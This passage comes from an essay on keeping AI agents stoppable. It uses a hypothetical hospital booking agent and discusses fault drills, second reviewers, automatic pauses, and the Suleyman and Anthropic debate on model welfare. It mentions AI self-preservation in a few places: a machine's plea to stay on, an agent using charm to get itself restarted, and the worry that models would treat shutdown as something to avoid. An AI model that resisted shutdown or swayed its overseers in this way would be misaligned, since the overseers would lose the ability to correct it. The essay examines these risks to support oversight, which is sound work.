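In a drill, the hospital would plant a fault and see whether the supervisor stops the agent. This would show whether the button works as people expect. About half of those who tried to switch off Horstmann's robot needed more than one attempt. Drills might also keep approval from becoming a habit, because a supervisor who expects planted faults has a reason to keep reading. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

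The planted faults must not reach real patients, and they can mislead the supervisor about real faults. With one planted fault a week and one real fault a year, 98 percent of the faults she sees are planted. This does no harm if she has to stop the agent either way, but it is dangerous if she learns to ignore faults that are "probably a drill". Better courses didn't solve the problem with Patriot, which also suggests keeping expectations modest.

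### A second person or an automatic stop

A second person who doesn't work with Ava every day won't have grown fond of it or just approved 50 of its requests. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

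Reviewers are much more likely to stop a dangerous command if one of them can block it alone. Two independent reviewers as careful as the testers, who refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, would stop about 25 percent if either could block a command, but less than 2 percent if both had to refuse it (0.136 × 0.136). The EU's rule has the safer structure because one doubtful reviewer is enough to prevent action.

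An outsider may lack local knowledge, though. Someone from another department may not know that a second doctor covered the clinic when the consultant was last away, and so may find the cancellations reasonable.

Automatic stops don't depend on anyone's willingness to halt the system. For example, the hospital could make the agent pause after 20 cancellations in an hour. In the coding study, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers refused. Lawmakers have also considered automatic stops for companion chatbots. A bill analysis from the California State Assembly defines a "crisis interruption pause", in which a chatbot stops replying after a user expresses an intention to harm themselves or others. The pause is meant to encourage the user to turn to a person. California has also enacted limits on chatbot sessions as part of a package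 to protect children (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

The main drawback is false alarms. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and a check wrongly stops 1 percent of the harmless ones (both figures are invented), it stops about 11 harmless commands for every dangerous one it catches. Each stop creates a permission prompt, because someone has to decide whether to let the agent continue, and people may approve it from habit. They may also stop looking for problems the check doesn't flag. If Ava is allowed to ask for the restart, its charm could again influence the decision.

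### Whether to design the reluctance away

Several of these measures are meant to make operators feel less for the machine. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, would see no loss in that, since he argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer (Business Standard, *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models*, 2026). In a 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he urged companies not to build systems that seem conscious, because people would believe the illusion and campaign for AI rights.

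Suleyman has since called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous", as TechSpot reports in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). He argues that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control. On this view, a model's plea to stay on and the pity it causes are both defects. New York's lawmakers seem to agree that AI companions are not sentient, at least where children are concerned. A New York State Senate bill bans companions from deceiving minors about their "mechanical and non-sentient nature".

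Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have *moral status*, meaning that they matter for their own sake. On 8 October 2026 it announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. According to Business Standard, the ban applies only in extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research. The best argument for such a rule is that it restricts users very little and prevents something terrible if the models can suffer. As described, the ban doesn't prevent anyone from stopping a model.

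The two companies therefore disagree less about the stop button than about how much weight to give an operator's reluctance to use it. If an AI system might have interests, a neutral shutdown display could become what Cummings calls a moral buffer, distancing the operator from a harm done to the machine. Someone who shares Anthropic's doubts has reason to worry about this, but Suleyman does not.

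A machine's plea is poor evidence of its interests, though. Researchers wrote the line about the dark for the Hungarian robot, and a language model can produce a similar one because people have written so many. A system that did have interests might never plead. Removing the plea from the operator's screen would therefore hide little useful information from her. But training models never to object anywhere would also remove whatever evidence their objections contain. The maker could instead log the objections for researchers to study.

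Concern for a model's welfare can also be a reason to stop it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* reports that Gemma 3, an open model, reliably expresses apparent distress over the course of a conversation. If that distress were real, stopping the conversation would be kind.

Suleyman's argument about control is harder to assess. A model that has learned that its welfare matters might well treat shutdown as something to avoid. But this prediction is about what models learn in training, and a company can forbid users from treating its models cruelly without teaching the models about the ban. Models may still learn about it from published text, which may include the company's policies.

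A pause that preserves the system could remove much of the conflict. Let *w* be the probability that the system has moral status and *L* the loss to it from being stopped, in the same minutes of tedious work as before. Someone who wants to weigh that loss, and to ignore mere awkwardness, should halt when

**p × H > C + w × L**

Suppose the supervisor with *p* = 0.5, *H* = 40 and *C* = 15, for whom *p* × *H* is 20, thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the agent matters for its own sake. If stopping it means permanent deletion, with a loss of 200 minutes, the right-hand side is 25 and she should leave it running. If stopping it means a pause, with a loss of 10 minutes, the right-hand side is 15.5 and she should stop it. Suleyman would set *w* at zero and stop it in both cases. Disagreement about moral status therefore matters less to the decision when stopping the agent destroys less, and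 this result doesn't depend much on the numbers, which are made up.

Suleyman and Anthropic could both accept the pause, for different reasons. Suleyman could favour it because it preserves the correct work and the evidence of what went wrong, and because nobody needs to tell the model that its welfare is at stake. Anthropic could accept it because it resembles the company's November 2025 promise to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

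The agreement would be incomplete, because a pause that nobody ends may be no better for the system than deletion. Storage can also conflict with other duties. A preserved model can be stolen or put back into service, and some of GPT-4o's users are still campaigning for the release of its weights. The booking agent's stored memory is full of patients' details, which the hospital can't keep indefinitely in case the agent matters. Someone there would eventually have to decide whether to delete it, but they wouldn't have to rush, because the agent would no longer be cancelling appointments.
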